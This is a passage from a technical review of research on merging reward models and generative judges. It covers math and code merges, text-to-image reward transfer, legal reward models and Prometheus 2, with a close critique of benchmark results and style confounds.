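Every LLaMA-2 merge scored lower than the original on Chat Hard and Safety. Lin and colleagues report no significant degradation in their main text, and their appendix acknowledges a drop in both categories. The largest drops were about 14 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs and 8 of the 740 Safety pairs, so any single drop could be due to chance.

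A bigger problem is that the original reward model already did worse than chance in both categories. It couldn't tell harmful replies from proper refusals, so there was no such skill for the merge to damage. The small losses therefore don't show that a reward model with good safety judgement would keep it after merging.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on another architecture, merging a public reward model based on Mistral-7B with MAmmoTH2-7B-Plus, again at λ = 0.35. RewardBench mathematics rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, while code fell from 93.5% to 92.6%. Best-of-16 accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.2% to 46.6%. Safety fell again, but this time Chat Hard improved. Lin and colleagues don't explain the mixed Chat Hard results. For Safety, they cite an earlier finding that reward models reason better when their training data contains no safety examples, which suggests a trade-off between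 safety and reasoning.

### How λ changes accuracy and the score gap

Lin and colleagues tried every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found that accuracy on RewardBench fell at large values. Their recommended range of 0.2 to 0.5 comes from the same RewardBench pairs as their main results, so for other models or subjects it is a starting point for a search. Using a small labelled set to choose λ gave better overall results than fine-tuning the reward model on that set.

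They also measured the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. As λ increased, the gap on the mathematics pairs first grew and then shrank. The gap on the code pairs shrank throughout, even while accuracy was rising.

These two trends are compatible because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model gives three code pairs gaps of 3, 2 and −0.2. It ranks two of them correctly, and the average gap is 1.6. If a merge changes the gaps to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, all three rankings are correct but the average falls to 0.87. Lin and colleagues suspect that the code gap shrinks because the original reward model was already good at code, with large gaps on many pairs, and diluting its weights made those gaps smaller.

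The mathematics curve is harder to explain because it rises and then falls. If the linear approximation from the earlier worked example held exactly, every score would change linearly as λ went from 0 to 1, and so would the average gap. The two sets of weights must therefore interact on mathematics, and the merged network computes something that a mixture of the parents' scores would not contain. This makes the approximation a poor guide to mathematics, where merging helped most.

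Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter there, but it can matter in reinforcement learning. If a merge halves all the score differences, the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point becomes twice as strong relative to the reward. A developer who noticed this could correct for it by rescaling the scores.

### More mathematics, or a more familiar style?

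Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to domain knowledge, but style could also explain them. As noted earlier, a judge could do well on RewardBench's mathematics pairs just by recognising the style of the reference solutions. The pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to MATH problems, and GPT-4 wrote all the wrong answers. Both mathematics models had been trained on similar problems. If merging made the reward model favour text that looks like a textbook solution, or stopped it from favouring GPT-4's fuller prose, accuracy would rise even if the model got no better at mathematics.

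The Mistral reward model's scores lend this some support. Before merging, it scored 55.0% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, hardly better than guessing, but 87.5% on Auto-J's mathematics pairs and 93.5% on RewardBench's code. The model could probably already follow some mathematics, and the merge probably helped because it stopped the model from being misled by some difference between the reference solutions and GPT-4's.

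The merges with larger gains on RewardBench improved less at picking correct answers to GSM8K problems, the opposite of what one would expect if the RewardBench gains measured mathematical judgement.

| Merge | Gain on RewardBench mathematics | Gain in best-of-16 on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 reward model + MetaMath | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-2 reward model + MAmmoTH | 17.0 | 5.2 |
| Mistral reward model + MAmmoTH2-Plus | 30.0 | 2.4 |

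Three merges are too few to be conclusive. The Mistral reward model started from a higher best-of-16 score and had less room to improve, and skill at competition problems may not improve results on grade-school ones. Still, if the 30-point gain had come from learning mathematics, best-of-16 accuracy should have risen by more than 2.4 points.

The strongest evidence that the merged model can tell good mathematics from bad comes from the best-of-16 test. One chat model wrote all 16 answers, so they vary much less in style than a textbook solution and a GPT-4 solution do. This makes the five-point improvement in picking the correct answer difficult to explain by a preference for one style. Some surface features may still correlate with correctness (a rambling answer is probably more often wrong), and MetaMath was trained on many problems derived from GSM8K's training set.

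The code pairs are even better controlled for style, because the rejected program is the reference program with a bug in it. In one problem, the program must work out how many times to lower buckets into a row of wells. The correct version rounds up after dividing the water by the bucket's capacity, and the faulty one rounds down. The reward model scored the faulty version higher before the merge and the correct one higher afterwards. In other pairs that the merge corrected, the bug was a stray space when joining strings, or a swapped 0 and 1 in a bit operation. On four problems, the correct program scored higher before the merge and the faulty one scored higher afterwards. In one of these, the faulty program differentiates polynomials but doesn't drop the constant term.

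Style can't explain such changes, but something other than knowledge might. A language model assigns higher probability to common code than to odd code, and a correct program is usually the more common one. HumanEval's solutions, from which these pairs derive, have also been public since 2021. The merged model may recognise the usual way to write a function without working out what the unusual version would do. This can be useful in a reward model, but it would fail on new problems where the right answer looks strange. The code test's 984 pairs also cover only 164 problems, each in six programming languages.

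Lin and colleagues also argue that each subject model helps most in its own subject. This is true for mathematics. The code model raised RewardBench mathematics by only 3.6 points, so the much larger gains from MetaMath and MAmmoTH can't be a general effect of mixing in another fine-tuned model. The claim fails for code on the larger benchmark, where merging with MetaMath gave 85.7% and merging with the code model gave 84.3%. The code model is ahead on Auto-J Eval, apparently by two pairs.

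Work on process reward models makes MetaMath's success with code less surprising. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the whole answer. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), process reward models trained on maths were about as good at selecting programs as ones trained on code, and improved results on code-generation benchmarks by 4% on average. The maths and code answers they selected also resembled each other more than unselected answers did (similarity scores of 30.95 and 26.75). These scores are consistent with step-checking being a general skill that carries over from maths to code, but also with the models learning to give high scores to answers with a certain structure, whatever the subject.

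A test that varies style and correctness separately would help, and published scores show how much it can change the assessment of a reward model. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports scores for three conventionally trained reward models on RewardBench's reasoning section and on another benchmark that checks whether a judge notices small content errors despite changes in style.

| Reward model | RewardBench, reasoning | Style-robust benchmark, mathematics |
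|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 96.1 | 54.7 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 93.6 | 59.8 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 92.8 | 71.4 |

The best model on RewardBench is the worst on the harder test, where it barely beats guessing. Lin and colleagues didn't run this kind of test. They also didn't try merging with a model fine-tuned on *wrong* solutions written in the same style as the right ones, which may be the most informative control. If that merge raised accuracy as much as merging with MAmmoTH did, style would explain the gain. The GSM8K and code results make it likely that merging transfers some real ability, but the gains of 17 and 30 points on RewardBench probably exaggerate how much.

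### Larger models, other subjects and training a policy

Lin and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion weights and two closely related subjects. They say they didn't test medicine, finance or law. They also didn't train a policy on a merged reward model, because reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and they lacked the computing power. That is a serious gap, since reward models are mainly used to train policies. Malik and colleagues stress that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model in their own setting instead of downloading the finished model. For a merge, that requires a model that specialises in the subject and comes from the developer's own model family, and such a model may not exist.

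There seem to be no close replications in new subjects. The closest example in law merges reward models that were all trained on preference pairs, so it doesn't avoid the need for labelling. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained three reward models for Chinese legal writing from Qwen3-8B. One judges style (how closely a text resembles real court documents), one judges whether an answer covers the relevant parties, facts, statutes and decisions, and one judges the chain of reasoning. They made the preference pairs by scoring answers against written rubrics, using a mix of simple rules and an AI judge. They then added all three task vectors to the base model at full strength.

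For style, the table shows how often each reward model preferred the genuine text to a machine-written one. For the other two, each reward model picked one of five answers from different language models, and the number measures the quality of its picks. The baseline is a random choice.

| Quality judged | Baseline | Specialist | Merged model | General reward model (Skywork) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
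| Style | 50.0 | 81.8 | 69.8 | 78.5 |
| Legal elements | 49.6 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning chain | 45.4 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 50.2 |

The merged model keeps 97% of the specialist's advantage over the baseline on legal elements, 62% on style and only 28% on reasoning. Cai and colleagues had hoped the three would combine well because their task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03. But the angle between task vectors was a poor predictor of how well they would combine, as it was for the reinforcement-learned models discussed earlier.

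The comparison with Skywork's model, in the last column, is more damaging. That model has the same number of weights as the merged model and no special legal training, yet it scored higher on all three tests, although it was trained on far more preference data. A developer who wanted a single model to judge legal answers would have done better to download Skywork's. A closer test of DogeRM's idea would be to merge Skywork's model with a legal language model fine-tuned from the same base.

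Another legal project, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), built new preference data instead of merging models. It found that general reward models performed poorly on its legal comparisons, so it created about 39,000 preference pairs, mostly from judicial examination questions with reference answers. Legal exam questions, like maths problems, can have known right answers, which let a developer make preference pairs without paying a lawyer to compare two essays. Merging has more to offer in subjects without such answers, but its results are also hardest to check there.

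Another approach is to start with a model that already has the knowledge and train it on preferences afterwards. *RM-R1* (2025) takes language models that already reason well and trains them as generative judges. One version, with 14 billion weights, scored higher on average than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and GPT-4o, and versions built on ordinary instruction-tuned models were competitive after learning from just 8,700 worked examples of judging. Merging a mathematics expert into a reward model is most necessary when the reward model's base is weak at mathematics, as LLaMA-2-7B was. Newer base models already have much of this knowledge.

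Preference training can also erase such knowledge. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether merging can restore it in reward models that score generated images. Preference training had clearly damaged HPSv3, a widely used model of this type. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 89.4% on tests of counting, spatial relations and matching captions to images, but HPSv3 averaged 76.5%. Su and colleagues trained a smaller reward model from a base with 2 billion weights, then merged it with that base in various proportions.

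The merge failed on both preference prediction and visual understanding. The unmerged reward model predicted human preferences best. On visual understanding, the merged models scored below a straight line between the two parents' scores, and did especially poorly when the base model had most of the weight. A mismatch between the reward head and the merged layers may partly explain this.

This differs somewhat from the DogeRM recipe, which adds a second task vector from MetaMath. Merging a reward model with its own base only shrinks the change that preference training made. The failure therefore shows that weakening the preference training doesn't bring back the lost knowledge. It doesn't show whether a separately trained visual expert would have helped.

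Su and colleagues converted existing sets of questions about images into new preference pairs, without human labelling. Each pair shows the same image with a correct and an incorrect description, so the reward model can't simply favour the more attractive image. Adding these pairs to the ordinary training data improved both visual understanding and the prediction of human preferences. The resulting reward model guided image generators better than HPSv3, which was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

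## Turning a text reward model into one that judges images

A text reward model can judge an answer about a photograph only by its wording. In 2025, Li and colleagues enabled two such models to process images by merging each with a vision-language model. Preference data is much more plentiful for text than for images. If preferences learned from text also apply to images, a developer could build a reward model that judges answers about images without collecting image preference data.

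### Building the judge

The vision parent is Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Its image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and an adapter passes them to a language model with 8 billion weights. The adapter's cross-attention layers let the language model use information from the image as it processes the text. The main text parent is Tulu-2.5-RM, an open reward model trained on UltraFeedback and several other sets of text preferences. Li and colleagues also tested Tulu-3-RM, which was trained on newer preference data. All three models descend from Llama-3.1-8B.

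The merged judge keeps the vision model's image encoder and adapter and the text model's reward head, and combines the two parents' transformer layers. Li and colleagues tried weighted averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with either task arithmetic or TIES, and used 400 labelled image pairs to choose the settings for each. For the merges with Tulu-2.5-RM, they chose λ = 0.3 for weighted averaging, which shrinks both parents' changes, and λ = 1 for task arithmetic, which keeps both in full.

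The merged judges were compared with three other methods. In the first, the vision model judges alone, prompted either to pick the better answer or to grade one from 1 to 5. In the second, the text reward model scores the text without seeing the image. In the third, the vision model describes the image based on the question, and the text reward model then scores the answer using the description and the question. This captioning method is the most natural comparison because it uses the same two parent models and also needs no training, though it has to generate a description every time.

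The table shows the results with Tulu-2.5-RM. VL-RewardBench measures accuracy on 1,250 labelled pairs. The other columns are best-of-8 tests, in which the vision parent wrote eight answers to each question and the judge picked one. TextVQA has 5,000 questions about text in pictures. MMMU-Pro has harder questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each. Its standard set gives the question as text, and its vision set puts the question inside a screenshot or photo.

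| Judge (% correct) | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Vision model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Captioning, then text reward model | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Merge: weighted averaging | 51.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 22.1 |
| Merge: task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 22.7 |
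| Merge: TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 | 29.1 | 22.6 |
| Merge: DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| Merge: DARE with TIES | 57.4 | 57.3 | 31.6 | 22.0 |

The best merge beats captioning by 16 points on VL-RewardBench and by 21 on TextVQA. It also scores higher on VL-RewardBench than the 90-billion-parameter version of the same vision model, which gets 56.2% when prompted to judge.

One benchmark item pairs a photo of a tray with the question of what is still on it. The right answer mentions two portions of fries, and the wrong one mentions two hot dogs and some fries. Tulu-2.5-RM, which can't process images, gave the wrong answer 1.21 and the right one 0.57, perhaps because the wrong one sounds more complete. The merge by DARE with task arithmetic gave the wrong answer 0.63 and the right one 2.59. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this raises the right answer's chance of being preferred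 from 35% to 88%. Weighted averaging also scored the right answer higher, but its chance is only 56%. Li and colleagues printed four such examples, all of which merging corrected.

### Why the rivals do worse than guessing

Both parents score well below 50% on *VL-RewardBench* because of how Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) selected its pairs. For general questions and for hallucination (answers that describe things not in the image), they had four small vision-language models judge a large pool of existing pairs, three times each, with the answers in random order. They kept only the pairs that all four models got wrong, then checked those by hand, which reduced 3,785 pairs to 932. The other 318 pairs test reasoning and did not go through this filter.

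Three quarters of the benchmark therefore consists of pairs that ordinary vision models judge incorrectly. If those models favor plausible-sounding detail, for example, the answer with that detail will usually be the wrong one. A judge with the same bias scores far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Merging could raise accuracy from 39% to 50% just by disrupting that bias.

The model merged by weighted averaging judged 51.0% of 1,250 pairs correctly, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The one merged using DARE with task arithmetic reached 59.7%, about 120 more correct pairs than guessing would give, which is too many to be luck.

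Merging has a smaller advantage on the unfiltered reasoning pairs, which allow a fairer comparison. The best merge scores 61.0%, compared with 57.2% for captioning, 56.6% for the vision model and 54.1% for the text reward model. It leads captioning by 12 pairs out of 318, which could be chance. On the 183 general pairs, no merge with Tulu-2.5-RM reached 50%. Most of the above-chance performance comes from the 749 hallucination pairs, which make up 60% of the benchmark. For this reason, Li, Wei and colleagues recommend averaging the three categories equally. On that measure, the best merge scores 57.3% and captioning 46.6%.

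The 400 pairs used for choosing settings give another reason for caution about the hallucination score. Li and colleagues sampled them without filtering from RLAIF-V, one of the datasets that went into the filter, and no merge they tried got more than 58% right. RLAIF-V's labels come from an AI model, and wrong labels would lower every judge's accuracy. Still, a reliable detector of hallucinations should do better on ordinary pairs than on pairs selected for difficulty. The merged judges may succeed partly because they lean the opposite way from ordinary vision models, for instance by preferring whichever answer claims less. That bias would help on pairs that fooled those models and be nearly useless elsewhere.

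### Taking the image away

Li and colleagues reran the merged reward models without the image to find out whether they use it. The table shows the model merged using DARE with task arithmetic, alongside the text reward model it came from.

| Test (% correct) | Text reward model | Merged, no image | Merged, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general | 43.2 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 31.4 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
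| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 54.1 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 38.9 | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| TextVQA | 42.6 | 36.2 | 58.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard | 29.8 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision | 21.4 | 20.8 | 22.4 |

Without the image, the merged judge's overall score on VL-RewardBench falls from 59.7% to 44.5%. The image therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21 points by which the merged judge beats the text reward model. The judge gets roughly 190 more pairs right with the image, and about 175 of those are hallucination pairs. The other 6 points remain even without the image, so mixing in the vision model's language weights must also change how the judge evaluates text.

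The test shows that the merged network responds to images, which was far from obvious, since its reward head had only ever scored text. It is weaker evidence that the network checks an answer against what the picture shows. The presence of any image might change how it scores, for example by lowering its scores for long descriptions. Showing it an unrelated photo would separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues did not report such a test.

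TextVQA gives better evidence that the judge checks answers against the image. Its answers are single words or short phrases, so neither style nor a general wariness of detail would help much in choosing among eight readings of a shop sign. Without the image, the merged judge does worse than a random pick. Adding the image raises its score by 10 points, and the TIES merge gains even more, going from 40.9% to 64.2%.

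It is less clear how useful that would be in practice. Li and colleagues sampled the eight answers at a temperature of 1.0, which makes them varied but individually worse than the model's most likely answer. They don't report the score for that answer, or for choosing the most common of the eight. Both methods require less compute than running a judge, and both would probably beat a random pick comfortably on questions with such short answers.

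The MMMU-Pro results give little support to merging. On the standard set, the best of five merging attempts beats a random pick by 2.4 points, or about 40 questions. The highest score on this set, 32.1%, came from merged judges that couldn't see the picture. Li and colleagues suggest that scores on the set depend more on the coherence of the written reasoning than on vision.

On the vision set, merging raises the score from 18.4% to as much as 22.7%, but the text reward model alone scores 21.4%. The question is inside the image and that model receives only the worked solutions, so it must be favoring the ones that sound competent. Merging adds at most 1.3 points to its score. Captioning scores 23.4%, higher than every merge, presumably because the caption can include the text of the question.

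### The same experiment with Tulu-3-RM

Replacing Tulu-2.5-RM with Tulu-3-RM raised the scores on VL-RewardBench and lowered most of those on TextVQA.

| Judge (% correct) | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Vision model alone | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Tulu-3-RM alone | 43.0 | 27.4 |
| Captioning, then Tulu-3-RM | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Merge: weighted averaging | 51.5 | 45.8 |
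| Merge: task arithmetic | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Merge: TIES | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Merge: DARE with task arithmetic | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| Merge: DARE with TIES | 63.2 | 56.9 |

The TIES merge scores 66.0% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as the 65.8% scored by GPT-4o, a leading commercial model when Li, Wei and colleagues tested it in 2024. But on TextVQA it picks a correct answer only 28.3% of the time, 20 percentage points below chance. Including the image barely affects its TextVQA score, which is 28.6% without the image, but raises its score on the hallucination pairs from 40.6% to 74.1%.

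Li and colleagues attribute the problem to Tulu-3-RM's weakness on TextVQA. It scored 27.4%, while a random pick gets 48.2%, so it must rate wrong answers above right ones fairly consistently. They don't explain why. Preference datasets for text consist mainly of longer responses, so its training data may have included few one-word answers. Tulu-2.5-RM also scored below a random pick, but only by 6 points.

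DARE with TIES avoided the problem. It scored 56.9%, twice as much as plain TIES with the same parents, but came fourth of the five merges on VL-RewardBench. A developer who chose the merge with the highest VL-RewardBench score would have deployed the one that is worst at reading text in pictures.

Vision also accounts for less of the stronger VL-RewardBench scores than it appears to. The judge merged with DARE and task arithmetic scores 53.3% without any image. That is 10 points above Tulu-3-RM, nearly half of the total gain of 22 points. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs, the best merge scores 58.5%, barely above captioning at 57.2% and each parent at 56.6%.

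### An unusually compatible pair

Meta left the language weights unchanged while training the vision model's adapter, so those weights should be the same as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model trained only on text. In effect, Li and colleagues merged a text reward model with a text chat model and attached an image encoder and adapter to the result.

This arrangement removes much of the usual risk that merging will dilute a skill, because all of the visual skill is in the encoder and adapter, which the merge copies unchanged. The only requirement is that the merged layers' internal representations stay close enough to those the adapter was trained to work with. That was a reasonable hope, since the chat model and the reward model were both fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B.

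A developer could skip the averaging and attach the encoder and adapter directly to the reward model, which is equivalent to weighted averaging with λ = 0. Li and colleagues included that setting when they plotted accuracy against λ. With Tulu-2.5-RM, accuracy on VL-RewardBench peaked at intermediate values of λ, so averaging helped there. On MMMU-Pro's vision set, small values worked better.

Most vision-language models are instead built by training the image encoder and the language model together, so the language weights themselves learn to handle images. Merging then averages these weights, which hold part of the visual skill, with weights from a reward model that has none. The image encoder may also send its output to layers that are no longer adapted to it.

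In *DRIFT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged four vision-language models with text models specialised in mathematics or reasoning. None of these models is a judge, but the merges also combine a vision-language model with a specialised text model. The table shows the change in points on three mathematics tests that use images.

| Vision model and text specialist | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
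|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next (Llama 3) + Dart-Uniform | +0.8 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Idefics (Mistral) + MetaMath | +1.4 | −5.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL + Qwen2-Math | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL + DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | −2.1 | −2.3 | −8.2 |

Huang and colleagues tried five merging recipes, including TIES and DARE, on the last pair. All five lowered the average score on a wider set of tests, from 44.7 to between 40.3 and 42.8. They then compared the parents' weights layer by layer. The weights had stayed fairly close together in the Llama and Mistral pairs but had moved much further apart in the Qwen pairs, which they think likely explains the failures.

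That explanation fits the table, but the distance is between the two parent models, so training the text specialist could have caused it just as well as visual training. LLaVA-Next's language weights were not frozen either, and its merge still helped slightly. Retraining the language weights on images seems to make merging riskier, but merging can still help.

In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged various text models into LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2-VL, and found that the choice of text model also matters. Merging Qwen2-VL with the instruction-tuned Qwen2 by task arithmetic raised its score on a test of following instructions about images from 33.0 to 76.1. Across nine merging methods, the average gain was 28.1 points on instruction following and 3.4 points on questions in Chinese or Japanese, but only about 1 point on the mathematics part of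 MathVista. More than 40% of the mathematics merges scored no higher than the original vision model.

Xu and colleagues suggest that following instructions depends little on whether the input is text or an image, while visual mathematics requires combining perception with reasoning. They also saw that merging in a mathematics model often improved performance on mathematical questions but reduced it on questions that mainly require looking carefully.

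When Li and colleagues merged Tulu-2.5-RM into a vision model, accuracy improved most on hallucination pairs and least on general pairs. This is surprising, because a general sense of what makes an answer helpful should be easier to transfer than the ability to check an answer against a picture. The frozen language weights may be the reason, because the merge left the parts of the model that process images unchanged. If so, the improvement on hallucination pairs is the result least likely to carry over to a vision model with retrained language weights.

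Xu and colleagues' experiments also help to explain why weighted averaging came last of the five recipes on VL-RewardBench with both reward models. Its two coefficients have to add up to 1. When Xu and colleagues imposed that rule on other recipes, the score was usually less than 5% below the best achievable, but in one case it was 25% below.

A direct test would merge Tulu-2.5-RM with a vision model that is also based on Llama-3.1-8B but has retrained language weights. Li and colleagues used only Llama models because they couldn't find a suitable reward model based on Qwen. Such models now exist, including the legal reward models described earlier, which started from Qwen3-8B.

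### Later judges of images, video and sound

Few researchers seem to have followed this route. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reviewed earlier merges of text models into vision models, and their only example involving a reward model was the experiment by Li and colleagues. The closest later work is by Su and colleagues, who tried and failed to restore an image reward model's visual understanding by merging it with its own base model.

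Su and colleagues also tried scoring images without a reward head. They asked the vision model whether a picture was a good image of its caption, used the probability of "Yes" as the score, and trained that probability on preference pairs. The model kept most of its visual understanding but predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately than one with a reward head. Nobody appears to have combined this kind of scoring with merging. Doing so would avoid attaching a head to layers it was not trained with.

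A company could make its reward model and vision model easier to merge by training both from the same checkpoint. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) gives a similar example in Aya Vision, whose developers started visual training from their own best text model and later merged the two models to preserve the text model's skill with text.

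Most groups that want to transfer text preferences to images do so by training. *MSRL* (2026) trains a generative judge by reinforcement learning in stages, starting with about a million labelled text examples while the image encoder stays frozen, then moving to captions and finally to real images. The goal is the same as in the merging experiment, but this judge is trained to apply its preferences to images. The experiments in *BaseReward* (2025) confirm that text preference data helps in training an image reward model, but adding image data did not improve performance on text. The paper suggests keeping separate reward models for text and images and choosing between them according to the input. Li and colleagues did not test their merged judge on text-only tasks, so it is still unknown whether a merged judge could handle both text and images.

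*MJ1* (2026) reports that even trained image judges still lag behind text judges, and that vision-language models rely too heavily on language priors and too little on the image. It also cites evidence that visual information largely stops spreading through the network well before the final layers. A reward head reads only the last layer, so a merged judge depends on earlier layers to put the image's content into a form that a head trained on text can score.

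No one seems to have published a merged judge of video or audio, and Xu and colleagues list both as future work. Existing video and audio judges are trained instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025) trains one model to judge text, images, video and audio, using 248,000 general preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with written descriptions of what the user prefers. *WavReward* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to turn an audio language model into a judge of spoken conversation.

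Merging also could not transfer some of the preferences needed to judge speech. For example, WavReward should detect an angry-sounding reply to a cheerful speaker, even though the words may be suitable. A text reward model has never had to compare two tones of voice, so it has no preference between them to transfer.

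## Merging judges that explain their verdicts

Generative judges have no reward head, so a developer can average two of them layer by layer, including the output layer. The format of the verdict is a harder problem, because some users want a grade for a single answer, others want a choice between two answers, and a small judge trained for one format often does badly at the other. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained a separate judge for each format and merged the two. Theirs was the first merged judge to become well known.

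### Two judges from one set of answers

The first judge was trained on the Feedback Collection, which contains 20,000 instructions with five answers each. These 100,000 examples are split equally among grades 1 to 5. Each example includes a reference answer and a rubric, which names a criterion and describes what earns each grade. The judge writes feedback before giving a grade.

For the second judge, Kim and colleagues built the Preference Collection out of the same answers. Each set of five answers forms ten pairs, which gives 200,000 pairs in total, and the answer with the higher existing grade wins each pair. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for each pair, describing what the two answers have in common and how they differ. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and found that 99.5% of the explanations fitted the verdict.

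Kim and colleagues fine-tuned both judges from Mistral-7B-Instruct, then repeated the experiment with the much larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. They merged each pair of judges with DARE-Linear, which is DARE followed by weighted addition. (An appendix lists plain averaging for the smaller model, but its published scores match the DARE-Linear row in the paper's comparison of methods.)

### Merging compared with joint training

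The obvious alternative to merging is to fine-tune a single judge on both collections mixed together. The table compares this joint training with merging, training on one format, and prompting the original model. The grading rows show the correlation between the judge's grades and GPT-4's for the same answers. The pair rows show the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, on which the judge agrees with the human choice.

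| Test | Prompting | Grades only | Pairs only | Joint training | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mistral-7B* | | | | | |
| Vicuna Bench, grading | 0.486 | 0.537 | – | 0.548 | 0.666 |
| MT-Bench, grading | 0.284 | 0.561 | – | 0.450 | 0.548 |
| FLASK, grading | 0.480 | 0.519 | – | 0.457 | 0.617 |
| HHH Alignment, pairs | 67.4 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 74.7 |
| MT-Bench, pairs | 63.8 | 56.8 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
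| Auto-J Eval, pairs | 60.9 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| *Mixtral-8x7B* | | | | | |
| Vicuna Bench, grading | 0.566 | 0.625 | – | 0.628 | 0.685 |
| MT-Bench, grading | 0.551 | 0.664 | – | 0.560 | 0.665 |
| FLASK, grading | 0.507 | 0.587 | – | 0.596 | 0.659 |
| HHH Alignment, pairs | 77.4 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| MT-Bench, pairs | 71.4 | 53.1 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Auto-J Eval, pairs | 73.6 | 65.9 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 80.0 |

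This table gives the smaller merged judge 0.617 on FLASK, the score in the paper's main results. The paper's own version of the table gives 0.659, which is the larger judge's score and was probably copied by mistake. The correction lowers the smaller judge's average on grading from 0.624 to 0.610 and doesn't change the ranking.

Merging beats joint training at grading. The merged judges average 0.610 and 0.670, the judges trained only on grades average 0.539 and 0.625, and the jointly trained judges average 0.485 and 0.595. On MT-Bench, though, the merged judges do no better than the judges trained only on grades.

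The results on pairwise tests vary with the size of the model. With Mixtral, the merged judge wins all three tests and leads the jointly trained judge by almost four points on average. With Mistral, its average lead is 0.4 points, and on HHH Alignment it gets 12 fewer of the 221 pairs right than the jointly trained judge does. Kim and colleagues ran the pairwise tests only once, so a lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that merging is better.

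They also conclude that joint training causes "negative task transfer", meaning that learning one format damages the other. This is true of grading, but training on grades as well did no visible harm on pairs, where the joint judge and the pairs-only judge are within half a point of each other at both model sizes.

All the grading scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which also wrote the explanations in the Preference Collection. The joint judge trained on the same text, so this didn't put it at a disadvantage. But a judge that agrees more with GPT-4 doesn't necessarily agree more with people. FLASK also includes human grades, and using those to compare merging with joint training would have been more informative.

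### The choice of merging method hardly matters

Kim and colleagues compared six methods on the smaller model. The averages below cover four tests for each format because they include a test set built the same way as each training collection. FLASK here uses human grades.

| Method | Grading (mean correlation) | Pairs (mean accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.652 | 78.1 |
| SLERP | 0.649 | 77.4 |
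| Task arithmetic | 0.582 | 78.9 |
| TIES | 0.614 | 78.6 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.655 | 78.6 |
| DARE-Linear | 0.660 | 78.4 |

SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line, makes almost no difference here, and DARE-Linear improves on plain averaging by only 0.008 in correlation and 0.4 points in accuracy. Kim and colleagues picked DARE-Linear using the same tests on which they report their main results, but the gaps between methods are too small for this choice to have inflated those results much.

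Task arithmetic is the exception, ranking first on pairs and last on grading. The judge it produced often used the wrong format, such as giving a number when the prompt asked which of two answers was better. The paper's formula for task arithmetic has coefficients α and 1 − α, which would make it identical to plain averaging. Since the two methods' scores differ, the coefficients actually used probably didn't add up to 1. If they added up to more than 1, the merged judge would show more of both parent models' behavior, which could explain the format errors.

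Plain averaging does well here, although it came last of five methods when Li and colleagues added vision to a text reward model. This is probably because both parent models already judge text and learned to do so from the same answers. Averaging preserves what the two models share and dilutes only what is unique to one of them.

Kim and colleagues also varied the weights in a plain average. Grading was best with equal weights, while choosing between answers was best when the grading judge had a weight of 0.3. They infer that training on pairs improves grading more than training on grades improves choosing between answers. The smaller model's results fit this, because merging raised its mean grading correlation from 0.539 to 0.610 but its accuracy on pairs only from 72.6% to 73.5%.

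### Testing the explanation

According to Kim and colleagues, merging works because the two formats are similar enough for one set of weights to serve both, but different enough for each parent model to contribute something. This is their best current interpretation, and it's hard to test without a measure of how similar two tasks are.

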